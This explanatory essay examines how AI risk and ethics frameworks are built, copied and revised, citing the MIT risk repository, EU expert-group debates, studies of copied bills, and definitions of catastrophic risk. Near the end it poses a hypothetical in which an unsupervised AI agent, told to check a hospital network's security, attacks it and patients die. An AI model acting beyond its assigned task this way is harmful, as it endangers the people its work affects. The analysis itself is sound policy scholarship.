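The MIT team released its classification in August 2024 with 23 subdomains. It added one for multi-agent risk in the third version, which it described in a paper dated March 2025 and released in April. According to *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary of the update by the law firm Burges Salmon, the new subdomain reflected recent research on complex interactions between agents.

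Only three of the 65 documents then in the repository covered multi-agent risk, and one of the three covered nothing else. The MIT team still created a category for it, as it had for AI welfare, which only one of the first 43 documents mentioned. Corrêa's team set a much higher bar for ethics principles, requiring more than ten documents to raise a concern. But the MIT team's addition also depended on judgement, because its rules exclude documents about a single category of risk, and a strict reader might have rejected the document that dealt only with multi-agent risk.

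That is the only subdomain the team has added since the first release, although the database has grown from about 770 risks to more than 1,700. The team put it at the end of the last domain, so nobody had to change tools built on the other 23 subdomains. Political scientists call this layering: people add new rules on top of old ones because replacing the old ones would be too difficult. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a revised set of priorities for AI safety research, is a similar case. One of the ten principles in its companion report on AI agents covers multi-agent stability.

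### Principles borrowed from medicine

Some categories in AI ethics are older than the field. In 1979, the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for medicine: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, compared six prominent sets of AI principles, which contained 47 principles in total. It found that the four medical principles covered most of them, and added a fifth, explicability, which means being able to understand how a system works and who is responsible for it.

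Their result is weak evidence that the six groups had borrowed from medicine, because Floridi and Cowls chose the medical categories themselves and almost any ethical demand can count as doing good or avoiding harm. The evidence of borrowing is better for later documents. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) points out that the European Commission's expert group on AI settled on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group's draft of December 2018 had used all five principles and credited AI4People, a project led by Floridi, who was also a member of the expert group.

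Medical ethics can explain only part of the usual list of AI principles. Transparency and privacy are among the five most common principles in AI guidelines, but neither is among the four principles of medical ethics. Hagendorff suggests that authors favour principles engineers can formalise, which would explain these two more easily.

Mittelstadt argues that AI developers adopted medicine's principles without the institutions that make them work. Doctors have a professional duty to put their patients' interests first. Licensing boards and ethics committees turn general principles into rules for particular cases and can punish those who break them. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and those in private companies owe their main duties to shareholders.

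The kinds of harm differ too. Medical ethics deals mostly with procedures on one person's body, while Mittelstadt notes that people may never directly experience the harm an AI system does to them. Consent lets a patient refuse an operation, but it doesn't help a voter when everyone else in town has read the same AI-generated rumour. A framework built around individual consent could easily miss the harm from the rumour, although a careful author could still fit it under justice or non-maleficence.

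### What can correct a fixed list

Medicine also offers the clearest evidence that people can revise established categories. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was mainly about professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to benefit patients. Respect for patients' choices became more important later. Mittelstadt emphasises the role of scandals in this change. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners. The Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis.

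Scandals draw attention to neglected risks, but slowly and only after people have suffered terrible harm. The Tuskegee study ran for 40 years before a newspaper exposed it in 1972. Waiting for an incident is an especially bad way to discover a risk that could kill thousands of people at once.

Researchers can learn from smaller incidents before a scandal occurs. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine frameworks that the MIT team added in December 2025. Two were based on records of real events, one using 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and the other using 135 involving chatbots. A taxonomy made this way depends less on what earlier authors thought important. It still omits harms that nobody reported or that have not happened yet, so it would be more useful for finding a new type of fraud than a new type of catastrophe.

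Continually updated databases are another remedy. Slattery told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that decision-makers who rely on incomplete overviews may develop "collective blind spots". The repository lets them check their lists against many others, and the addition of multi-agent risk shows that its maintainers respond to new research. But keeping it current is hard. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) promised quarterly updates in 2025, yet the project's version history lists only two that year, in April and December. The database also includes only English-language documents, so it would omit a risk described only in Chinese. Companies that adopted the 23 original subdomains will miss the twenty-fourth unless they check for updates.

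Legislators can also require companies to look beyond a list. The EU's AI Act introduces its examples of systemic risk with the words "include, but are not limited to", which allows for other risks but does not require anyone to identify them. The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Its signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks from their models. This process starts with five broad types of risk, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights, and must take account of incidents and near misses.

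The code is too new to show whether this duty works, but SaferAI gave the companies low scores on finding unlisted risks, so they have plenty of room to improve. A company could formally satisfy the code by holding one workshop a year and concluding that the four named risks are enough. A better test would be whether signatories begin reporting risks missing from the code's list and then pay for tests of those risks.

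Requiring companies to justify exclusions would address the unexplained gaps that SaferAI found in their policies. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, already requires organisations that follow it to compare their safeguards with those in an annex and justify any they leave out. This rule covers safeguards, but a regulator could apply the same rule to a list of risks.

Company law provides some evidence about such rules. Firms listed in Britain must comply with a code of corporate governance or explain why they do not. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud found in 2010 that compliance had increased over time, but that firms departing from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. An AI company could similarly write that a risk is "outside the scope of this framework" without explaining why. The rule would work better if someone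 could reject poor explanations, but even then it could apply only to risks already on the regulator's list.

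## Whether agreement shows consensus or copying

If authors take categories from one another, counting the documents that share a category overstates how many people have judged it important. Anthropologists have known about a version of this problem since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage and descent in about 350 cultures. Tylor found that certain customs tended to go together, and concluded that societies pass through similar stages as they become more complex. Francis Galton objected that some of the cultures might have borrowed their customs from neighbours or inherited them from common ancestors. If ten villages learned a custom from an eleventh, the eleven villages provide only one observation of how the custom arose.

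Galton's problem is the difficulty of telling whether societies share a practice because they developed it independently or because it spread between them. Naroll's *Two Solutions to Galton's Problem* distinguished similarities that come purely from diffusion, similarities that arise because a practice serves the same function in different societies, and mixtures of the two. The similarities between AI frameworks are probably mixtures, since companies face similar dangers and also read one another's policies.

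### The effective number of documents

Documents that influenced one another contain only as much information as some smaller number of independent documents. That effective number is

*n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*,

where *n* is the number of documents and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0, every document counts in full. If *r* is 1, all of them together count as one.

The formula describes what happens when we average several opinions. Suppose *n* people guess the weight of an ox. If their errors are independent, high guesses cancel low ones, and the variance of the average (a measure of how far it tends to miss) is 1/*n* of the variance of a single guess. If they overheard one another, some of their errors fall on the same side and do not cancel. The variance of the average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variance of a single guess. The effective number is the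 size of an independent crowd whose average would be as accurate.

| Documents | Effective number at *r* = 0.1 | Effective number at *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 84 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 3.3 |

Nobody has measured *r* for AI frameworks, so 0.1 and 0.3 are only illustrations. The 84 guidelines that Jobin's team surveyed would be worth about nine independent documents if *r* were 0.1, and about three if it were 0.3. Surveying more documents would add little. Going from 84 to 200 adds the equivalent of about half an independent document at *r* = 0.1, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) includes a proof that the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already found that such upper limits tend to be "remarkably low".

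*r* is hard to measure because it refers to shared errors, not shared content. Two frameworks may both list cyberattacks simply because cyberattacks are dangerous. To find shared errors, someone has to know which entries are wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether nine AI models made independent errors. The models judged whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. AI risk frameworks have no such answer key, though expert ratings like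 those in the 2026 Delphi survey could serve as a rough substitute.

The formula also works best when all the documents are about equally correlated, but frameworks come in clusters. Suppose that eight of ten documents are copies of one text and the other two were written independently. The average correlation is then about 0.62, which gives an effective number of 1.5. But a reader who traced the copying could count the eight copies as one and find three independent documents, information that is lost in the average.

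### Shared wording

A long passage that appears in two documents is the easiest sign of copying to find, because a computer can search for it. One common method breaks each text into overlapping sequences of words and counts how many the two texts share. Take these two invented rules:

- Schools should tell parents when teachers use AI to grade work.
- Schools should tell parents when staff use AI to grade essays.

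Each rule has 11 words and so nine three-word sequences, starting with "schools should tell" and "should tell parents". Five of the nine appear in both rules. The two rules contain 13 different sequences between them, so their similarity is 5/13, or 38 per cent. Each rule has seven five-word sequences, and only one, "schools should tell parents when", appears in both. Short sequences pick up stock phrases that any two texts on a subject might contain, while long ones miss copying where a few words were changed.

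Matching at either length would miss a paraphrase. "Families have a right to know if software marks their child's homework" imposes nearly the same duty as the first rule but shares no sequence with it. Text matching can therefore show that somebody reused a text, but a low score does not show that the authors thought independently.

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a report by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, used a looser method. It compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and April 2025, with three model bills, which are templates that an organisation offers to legislators. The human resources software company Workday reportedly wrote one template, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC)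 each wrote one of the others. The software split the texts into sentences, ignored any shorter than ten words, and counted the insertions and deletions needed to turn one sentence into another. A bill counted as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences had a match of 80 per cent or more in the bill.

Twelve bills were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee template, nine to Workday's and four to ALEC's. That is at most 25 bills, or 1.4 per cent of the total. One of them, the AI Civil Rights Act in Congress, follows the Lawyers' Committee template almost sentence by sentence but leaves out the template's title on data security.

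These figures probably understate copying. The researchers looked for only three templates, so they would have missed bills that borrowed from one another. They also trimmed the 245 longest bills to the passages around AI keywords, keeping 23 per cent of the text on average. The count also depends on the cut-off. A Connecticut bill that reporters at The Record had earlier linked to Workday's template fell below it, although the software found an Oklahoma bill that the reporters had missed.

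*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper from April 2026, covers more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. It reports that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions, while repetition within a state was common. Some of this repetition is routine, because legislators often reintroduce failed bills and many introduce the same bill in both chambers.

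New York's adoption of California's frontier AI law is an exception to this pattern, but it came in 2026, after the periods the two studies cover. The studies also count every bill equally, although most bills never become law. Copying could be rare among bills and still have a large effect if the few copied bills are the ones governors sign.

Copying seems to be more common in schools' AI guidance. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,539 pages of guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. It searched for shared sequences of five, eight and ten words and found that some states had copied a template from the nonprofit TeachAI almost word for word. It also found that 78 per cent of the documents cited TeachAI.

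References can reveal borrowing that text matching misses, but authors cite documents for many reasons. Memon and colleagues therefore separated two kinds of reference. In some, a state acknowledged taking something specific from another state, as when Wisconsin described material as "borrowed from" Washington. In others, a state only listed another state's guidance as a resource, and that guidance may not have influenced it at all.

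### Timing

Dates can rule out a claim of copying, or reverse it, because a document cannot have influenced one that was already finished. The Lawyers' Committee released its template in December 2023, yet four of the 12 bills similar to it date from that year. Unless those bills' sponsors saw a draft or amended their bills later, the template probably includes text from existing bills, or they all share an older source. Pham and colleagues discuss the matches as a way to trace the template's reach, but some of the template's text may have come from these four bills.

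Publication dates cannot prove that one framework copied another, because many authors may respond to the same event at once. Faveri and Bhasin (2026) warn in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* that researchers who ignore timing may mistake coincidence for communication or pressure between governments. They coded 74 national AI strategies published from 2017 to 2025 and three regional ones.

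| Content of the strategy | National strategies (of 74) |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

They call the result divergence within convergence, meaning that governments adopt similar general language but act on it differently. For example, fewer than 30 of the strategies encourage public consultation, and fewer than 35 include respect for human dignity as a principle. They conclude that governments have less and less time to solve AI policy problems independently.

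The study's evidence for that conclusion is thin. It counts how many strategies contained each theme in each year, and those totals rise and fall with the number of strategies published. It also counts a country's original strategy and its updates as separate documents. When a government repeats its priorities in an update, that is a clear case of Galton's problem, because the repetition adds almost nothing to the evidence that countries agree. The study usefully shows which themes the strategies share, but not how they came to share them.

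The timing of the school guidance documents fits diffusion better. Oregon issued the first in August 2023, and the states' references to one another concentrate on early publishers such as Oregon and Washington. We would expect this if later states consulted earlier ones, although early documents have also had more time to collect references.

### Shared peculiarities

Scholars group medieval manuscripts by their shared mistakes, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. The same reasoning applies to policy documents. Suppose an author who copies a framework always keeps a certain feature. If 60 per cent of independent authors would have included that feature, finding it in both documents multiplies the odds of copying by only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If one independent author in a thousand would have included it, the odds increase a thousandfold.

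A shared drafting slip is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared commitment to privacy. The stray phrase "such mitigation" in the federal FRONTIER Act draft is one such slip. Pham and colleagues also mention that three definitions in the AI Civil Rights Act refer to one another in a circle, so none can be fully understood without the others. If a different bill contained the same circle, its drafters would almost certainly have worked from the same text.

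Shared peculiarities cannot show who copied whom, because both documents may have copied a third. Careful borrowers also remove peculiarities, so this test mainly detects copying by authors who worked quickly.

Copying is hard to detect from the omission of widely neglected risks. If almost every framework omits a risk, its absence from two of them is very weak evidence that one copied the other. The same applies to enforcement rules, which most newsroom guidelines lack. A shared omission is good evidence of copying only if most other frameworks cover the risk.

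### People asked separately

One way to avoid copying is to question people who have never seen one another's answers. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia about the eleven principles that Jobin's team had found in the guidelines. Each participant imagined a medical, financial or educational setting and made 11 choices, each between two imaginary AI systems. Each system had four randomly selected principles, so participants often had to give up one principle to get another. The researchers estimated how much each principle increased a system's chance of being chosen.

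| Principle | Rank in the guidelines | Rank among users |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1 | 3 |
| Justice and fairness | 2 | 2 |
| Non-maleficence | 3 (tied) | 5 |
| Responsibility | 3 (tied) | 6 |
| Privacy | 5 | 1 |
| Beneficence | 6 | 8 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 7 | 9 |
| Trust | 8 | 4 |
| Sustainability | 9 | 10 |
| Dignity | 10 | 7 |
| Solidarity | 11 | 11 |

The two rankings are similar, with a correlation of about 0.7 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The five most common principles in the guidelines are all among the users' top six. Few participants can have read many AI ethics guidelines, so the similarity suggests that the guidelines reflect concerns that ordinary people also have. Guideline writers could have arrived at much of the list without copying.

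However, the average ranking doesn't show how many participants were largely indifferent. The researchers divided participants into four groups by their choices. The largest group, 47 per cent, had a weak preference for responsibility and no clear preference for any other principle. Another 32 per cent valued nearly all the principles moderately, 13 per cent cared mainly about privacy and 8 per cent mainly about avoiding harm.

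Preferences also differed between countries. Chinese participants gave much less weight to privacy and non-maleficence than the average, and preferred justice and transparency. Australians gave both privacy and non-maleficence more weight than the average. Some of this may not be cultural. The Chinese participants came from a different recruitment platform, and their estimated preferences were weaker for nearly every principle, which is also what more haphazard choices would produce. The researchers' test showed that the countries differed in preferences, in consistency or in both, but it could not distinguish between these possibilities. Haphazard choices would not explain why privacy, the favourite overall, was not the favourite in China.

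The setting also mattered. Avoiding harm became more important when the imaginary system gave medical advice, and fairness came first when it assessed a loan.

Like the Delphi survey, the study could not reveal anything missing from its starting list. Someone worried about AI escaping human control had no way to express that worry, except perhaps by choosing the system designed to avoid harm.

### When principles conflict

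The ethics surveys found that authors who endorse the same principle often want different things. Mittelstadt argues that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are "essentially contested concepts", meaning that reasonable people interpret them differently because their political and philosophical beliefs differ. Two universities might both promise fair AI in admissions. If one applies the same grade requirement to everyone and the other gives extra credit to applicants from poor schools, each could sincerely call the other's system unfair.

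He therefore warns against mistaking a compromise on abstract words for a consensus. A committee with members from industry, government and civil society can agree on "fair AI" because the phrase commits none of them to a particular policy. The developer then has to decide what the phrase means. There is also no universally accepted ranking for cases in which two principles conflict. Agreement on a principle also does not justify the detailed rules people derive from it. Everyone may agree that privacy matters without agreeing on whether a hospital should delete its patients' scans after one year or ten.

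*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares eight principles from a Chinese government committee with seven requirements from the European Commission's expert group on AI. Both documents promote fairness, privacy, safety and transparency. But the European group states that AI development must be fair, while the Chinese committee asks developers to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". The European group also emphasises individuals who may face discrimination because of gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese committee emphasises regional inequality and data monopolies. On transparency, the European group requires transparent processes, and the Chinese committee wants continuous improvement.

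Fung and Etienne's most important example is privacy. They say that Europeans use the word to mean protection from both companies and the state, while the Chinese principle protects people from companies and criminals but leaves the state with full access to their data. European and Chinese officials could therefore reach opposite decisions on a proposal to put facial recognition cameras in every railway station, even though both value privacy and safety.

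Fung and Etienne trace these differences to Confucian and Enlightenment traditions, a very broad explanation for two documents written by committees in 2019. Some of their evidence also comes from law and public opinion rather than the principles themselves. Chinese law has changed since they wrote, and the Personal Information Protection Law of November 2021 sets some rules for state bodies too. They also cite a Carnegie Endowment study that found AI surveillance in 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies, so a government's stated principles may be a poor guide to what it does. But readers can see the difference between "must be fair" and "as much as possible" in the texts without accepting any theory of culture.

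They conclude that the two sets of principles are complementary and that countries should adopt both. This may be too optimistic. A developer can combine European protections for individuals with Chinese efforts to reduce regional inequality, but it cannot give the state full access to personal data while also protecting that data from the state.

### Borrowing as endorsement

Agreement on words can still be useful. Mittelstadt himself calls high-level consensus encouraging, and credits the principles of medical ethics with giving doctors a common language for identifying problems. Two governments that both recognise privacy as a principle have a starting point for negotiating over data. Citizens can also hold an organisation to account more easily if it has made a promise, even a vague one.

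Borrowing can also reflect a considered judgement. If a second doctor reads the first doctor's diagnosis, examines the patient and agrees, the second opinion is worth more than a copy but less than an independent opinion. Likewise, a legislature that debates another state's bill, hears objections and passes most of it has decided that those provisions are worth having. A count of the governments that support a rule should include all of them, wherever they found the text. Galton's problem arises only when somebody uses that count as evidence that the rule is right.

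Changes are the best sign that a borrower thought about the text. A school department that adapts TeachAI's template to its own state has probably read it closely. One that reproduces the template unchanged may have studied it and agreed with every line, or may have copied it quickly to meet a deadline. Memon and colleagues tested for local judgement by checking whether states' priorities matched their circumstances, such as the share of rural residents, school funding and party politics, and found no relationship.

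This is what we would expect if many states had followed the same models, but it is weak evidence. With only 36 documents, the test could easily have missed moderate relationships. It also has almost nothing to compare on topics that nearly every state covers. Data privacy, for example, appears in all but one of the documents (97 per cent). Schools in every state must also follow the same federal law on student records, so the states would have covered privacy even if they had never read one another's guidance.

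A borrower's endorsement also covers only the risks it considered. Legislators who debate ten topics and adopt all ten have not judged an eleventh that nobody proposed. A borrowed list may therefore be some evidence that the listed risks matter, but it is almost no evidence that the missing ones do not.

### How much the agreement is worth

Shared wording is the clearest sign of copying. When documents have long passages in common, readers should count them as one source unless the later authors explain why they kept the text. Such copying seems rare among American AI bills, and copying between states mostly involves definitions. A shared definition of an AI system is not evidence that two legislatures rank its dangers alike.

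The agreement on categories is partly real. Users who had no part in writing the guidelines favour roughly the same principles, and copying between organisations doesn't easily explain that. But the agreement is shallow, since Chinese and European authors attach different duties to the same words. Nobody knows how many authors reached their lists independently. The 84 guidelines in Jobin's survey are good evidence that concern about privacy and fairness is widespread, but poor evidence that any particular set of categories is complete.

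Text matching is almost useless for detecting copied structure, so researchers have to rely on acknowledgements, drafts and interviews. Anthropic acknowledged METR's influence, and later companies could read Anthropic's policy before they wrote their own. The similar structure of the twelve company policies is therefore weak evidence that the structure works. Better evidence would come from results, such as whether the tests detect dangerous abilities early enough for the safeguards to be ready.

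## How catastrophic risk entered the frameworks

Few AI ethics guidelines discussed catastrophic risk in 2019, but the frontier safety frameworks of 2026 are almost entirely about it. One of the earliest and best-known lists of AI principles included the subject, so authors could have copied it from the start, but most left it out until companies began publishing safety policies in 2023.

### Principles from 2017 to 2019

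The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* came out of a conference in California in January 2017. The last five of the 23 principles are under the heading "Longer-term Issues". One calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". Another calls for strict control of systems that can improve or copy themselves. The final principle calls for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

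The organisers surveyed attendees before the conference, had small groups revise the draft there, and then polled everyone on each version. Every principle in the final list had at least 90 per cent support, according to the Future of Life Institute. But many attendees already worked on extreme risks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2017) reported that all three of its co-founders gave talks or sat on panels. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought.

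The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) also cover long-term risk. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the main drafter, and leading Chinese universities endorsed them. One clause encourages continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and another warns against a "malicious AI race". The Asilomar principles cover the same topics in different words, so the overlap is only weak evidence of borrowing. The Beijing clause on superintelligence is also milder, since it encourages research and does not mention catastrophe.

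The OECD's ministers had adopted their principles three days earlier. Those principles cover robustness and safety but not superintelligence or general AI. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) called the OECD text "bland" and the Beijing principles more substantive, partly because they acknowledged these risks.

### What the European experts cut

The European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, the AI HLEG, published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* in December 2018. Its five principles came from AI4People, whose sources included the Asilomar list, but the draft has no separate counterpart to that list's clauses on catastrophe. Those clauses would fit most naturally under non-maleficence, but the draft's explanation of that principle covers matters such as discrimination, misuse of data, political polarisation and environmental damage.

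Elsewhere in the draft, a short subsection covered long-term risk. Its three examples were AI with subjective experience, AI that acts on its own moral judgements, and general AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. A footnote explained that a self-improving system might stop sharing human values even if its designers had carefully built them in, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived each round of improvement. The drafters called such scenarios speculative and perhaps very improbable, but thought the potential harm justified investing in research to reduce the uncertainty. They reported that the subsection had been "highly controversial" and that members disagreed about how worrying these scenarios were.

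The final guidelines of April 2019 still contain a paragraph on longer-term concerns. It calls for regular assessments but no longer for investment, and the examples are now in a footnote, which adds that many members consider them unrealistic. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, overstates the cut by saying that the section disappeared and left only the footnote.

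One of those members was the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best in the world. He also complained that they "ignore long-term risks". Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes another passage, in which Metzinger wrote that the substance on long-term risks had been "destroyed". The second description is closer to what happened, because Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who shared Metzinger's disappointment, had helped him prepare text that the group did not use.

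Metzinger mainly blamed industry. Klöver and Fanta count 26 members from companies and their lobbying associations, compared with four experts in ethics. The evidence for industry influence is strongest on the "red lines", a list of uses of AI that Europe should never permit. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the retailer Zalando, had proposed several, including autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. Metzinger and other members told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives pressed for the term's removal. It was gone by the public draft. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, contrasts the "critical concerns" in that draft with the "Red Lines" in an earlier leaked version. In *AI at the service of society*, a presentation at the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger said that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

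Industry pressure is a weaker explanation for the cuts to long-term risk. Klöver and Fanta report that the academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if those concerns stayed in the document. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, recalls in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that opinions on general AI often did not divide along stakeholder lines. She had reasons to defend a process she helped run, but the interviews support her on this point. She considers general AI the clearest case of irreconcilable opinions among the more than 500 people who commented on the draft.

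The European group adopted its guidelines by consensus, which gave determined minorities a lot of influence. Asilomar's 90 per cent threshold was also demanding, yet its clauses on catastrophe passed, so the choice of participants probably mattered more than the voting rule. Anyone who later copied the European group's seven main requirements got a list with no separate item for catastrophe, and might not have known that the experts had argued about it.

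### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The same disagreement became a public dispute in 2023, after leading AI scientists and company executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics objected that such warnings distract from existing harms, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. An editorial in *Nature* that June argued that the image of an all-powerful machine also helps technology companies, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Some experts had made a similar point before ChatGPT. One, interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, observed that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to tell, but that this does not make superintelligence the greatest risk.

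The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, replied to the editorial with *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even at that probability, an event that would kill all eight billion people has an expected toll of 800 deaths. Dismissing the risk therefore requires extreme confidence, which Price thinks *Nature*'s editors had no grounds for.

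One objection to Price's rule is that it would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts have claimed for AI disasters are far from tiny. Such probabilities are a good reason to take the risk seriously, but they do not determine how much of a limited budget it should get. A regulator also has to consider what the money would achieve. It may know how to reduce discrimination in lending but have no idea how to make superintelligence safe. Price wants one community to work on both near and distant risks.

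In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups.

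Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be. The table gives the difference in ratings between people who read the existential headlines and the control group.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
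| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*\* Statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.*

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk, as intended. The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction. Hoes and Gilardi ran a larger experiment in June, partly to check the earlier ones, and found a small rise instead. Given that experiment's margin of error, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

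This is good evidence against distraction in public opinion, at least in the minutes after someone reads the news. It is weaker evidence about frameworks, because a participant can rate two risks highly without choosing between them, while a drafting committee has limited time and space. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the people who write frameworks or decide their budgets.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that harms closer to daily life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern. Public demand is therefore unlikely to explain why catastrophe is so prominent in company policies and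 state laws.

### How the template made some catastrophes standard

The frontier safety template better explains the prominence of catastrophic risk. Its structure would work for any measurable harm, but the first companies to use it applied it to catastrophes. A company that adopted the structure also needed a danger serious enough to justify holding back a product, and its competitors' policies already included examples, such as biological weapons. Governments reinforced this focus in the Bletchley Declaration, which they issued after the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) notes that the declaration emphasised risks at the frontier, including misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity.

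California shows how much difference the template made. In 2023 its legislators passed a resolution supporting the Asilomar principles (AGORA, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, 2023). The copy on LegiScan includes the clause on catastrophic or existential risks. The resolution treated the principles as guiding values and did not define a catastrophe or specify what a developer should do about one. Two years later, Senate Bill 53 did both and added fines. By then, companies had published frameworks that legislators could turn into a requirement.

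Copying therefore spread attention to catastrophic risk, which most AI principles had left out. Legislators in New York and Illinois could adopt a working definition of catastrophe without first settling the argument that had divided the European experts. Attention probably spread faster than it would have if every company and state had studied the subject from scratch.

### What counts as a catastrophe

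California's definition of catastrophic risk has conditions besides its well-known numerical thresholds. The statute, as it appears on Counsel Stack, requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm. It excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and any risk from the federal government's lawful activity.

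The 2025 Delphi survey, which *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports, used a much higher threshold but included more kinds of harm.

| | California's statute | Delphi survey |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than 1 million deaths |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in property damage | More than $100 billion in losses |
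| Harm to institutions or rights | Not included | Included if it affects a whole civilisation |
| Time limit | A single incident | Five years |
| Cause | Help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised attack or crime, or escape from control | Any of 24 risks |

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to check the security of a hospital network and leaves it unsupervised. The agent attacks the network, equipment fails and 60 patients die. This is a catastrophe under California's definition because an unsupervised cyberattack has killed more than 50 people in one incident. On the Delphi survey's scale, 1 to 99 casualties are only "substantial" harm, two levels below catastrophic. If criminals had directed the agent at every step, California's definition would probably not cover the attack either, because its clause on cyberattacks applies only when there is no meaningful human oversight.

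Suppose that, over four years, the ruling parties of most large countries use AI surveillance and automated censorship to make it impossible to vote them out, without killing anyone. The Delphi survey's scale gives "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" as an example of catastrophic harm. California's definition would exclude this outcome however long it lasted, because it involves no deaths, property damage or single incident.

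The two thresholds serve different purposes. A law that applied only to risks of a million deaths would let developers ignore a model that could kill thousands, while a survey with a threshold of 51 deaths would put an industrial accident in the same category as a world war. Assuming that "catastrophic" means the same thing in both can mislead readers, because the casualty thresholds differ by a factor of about 20,000.

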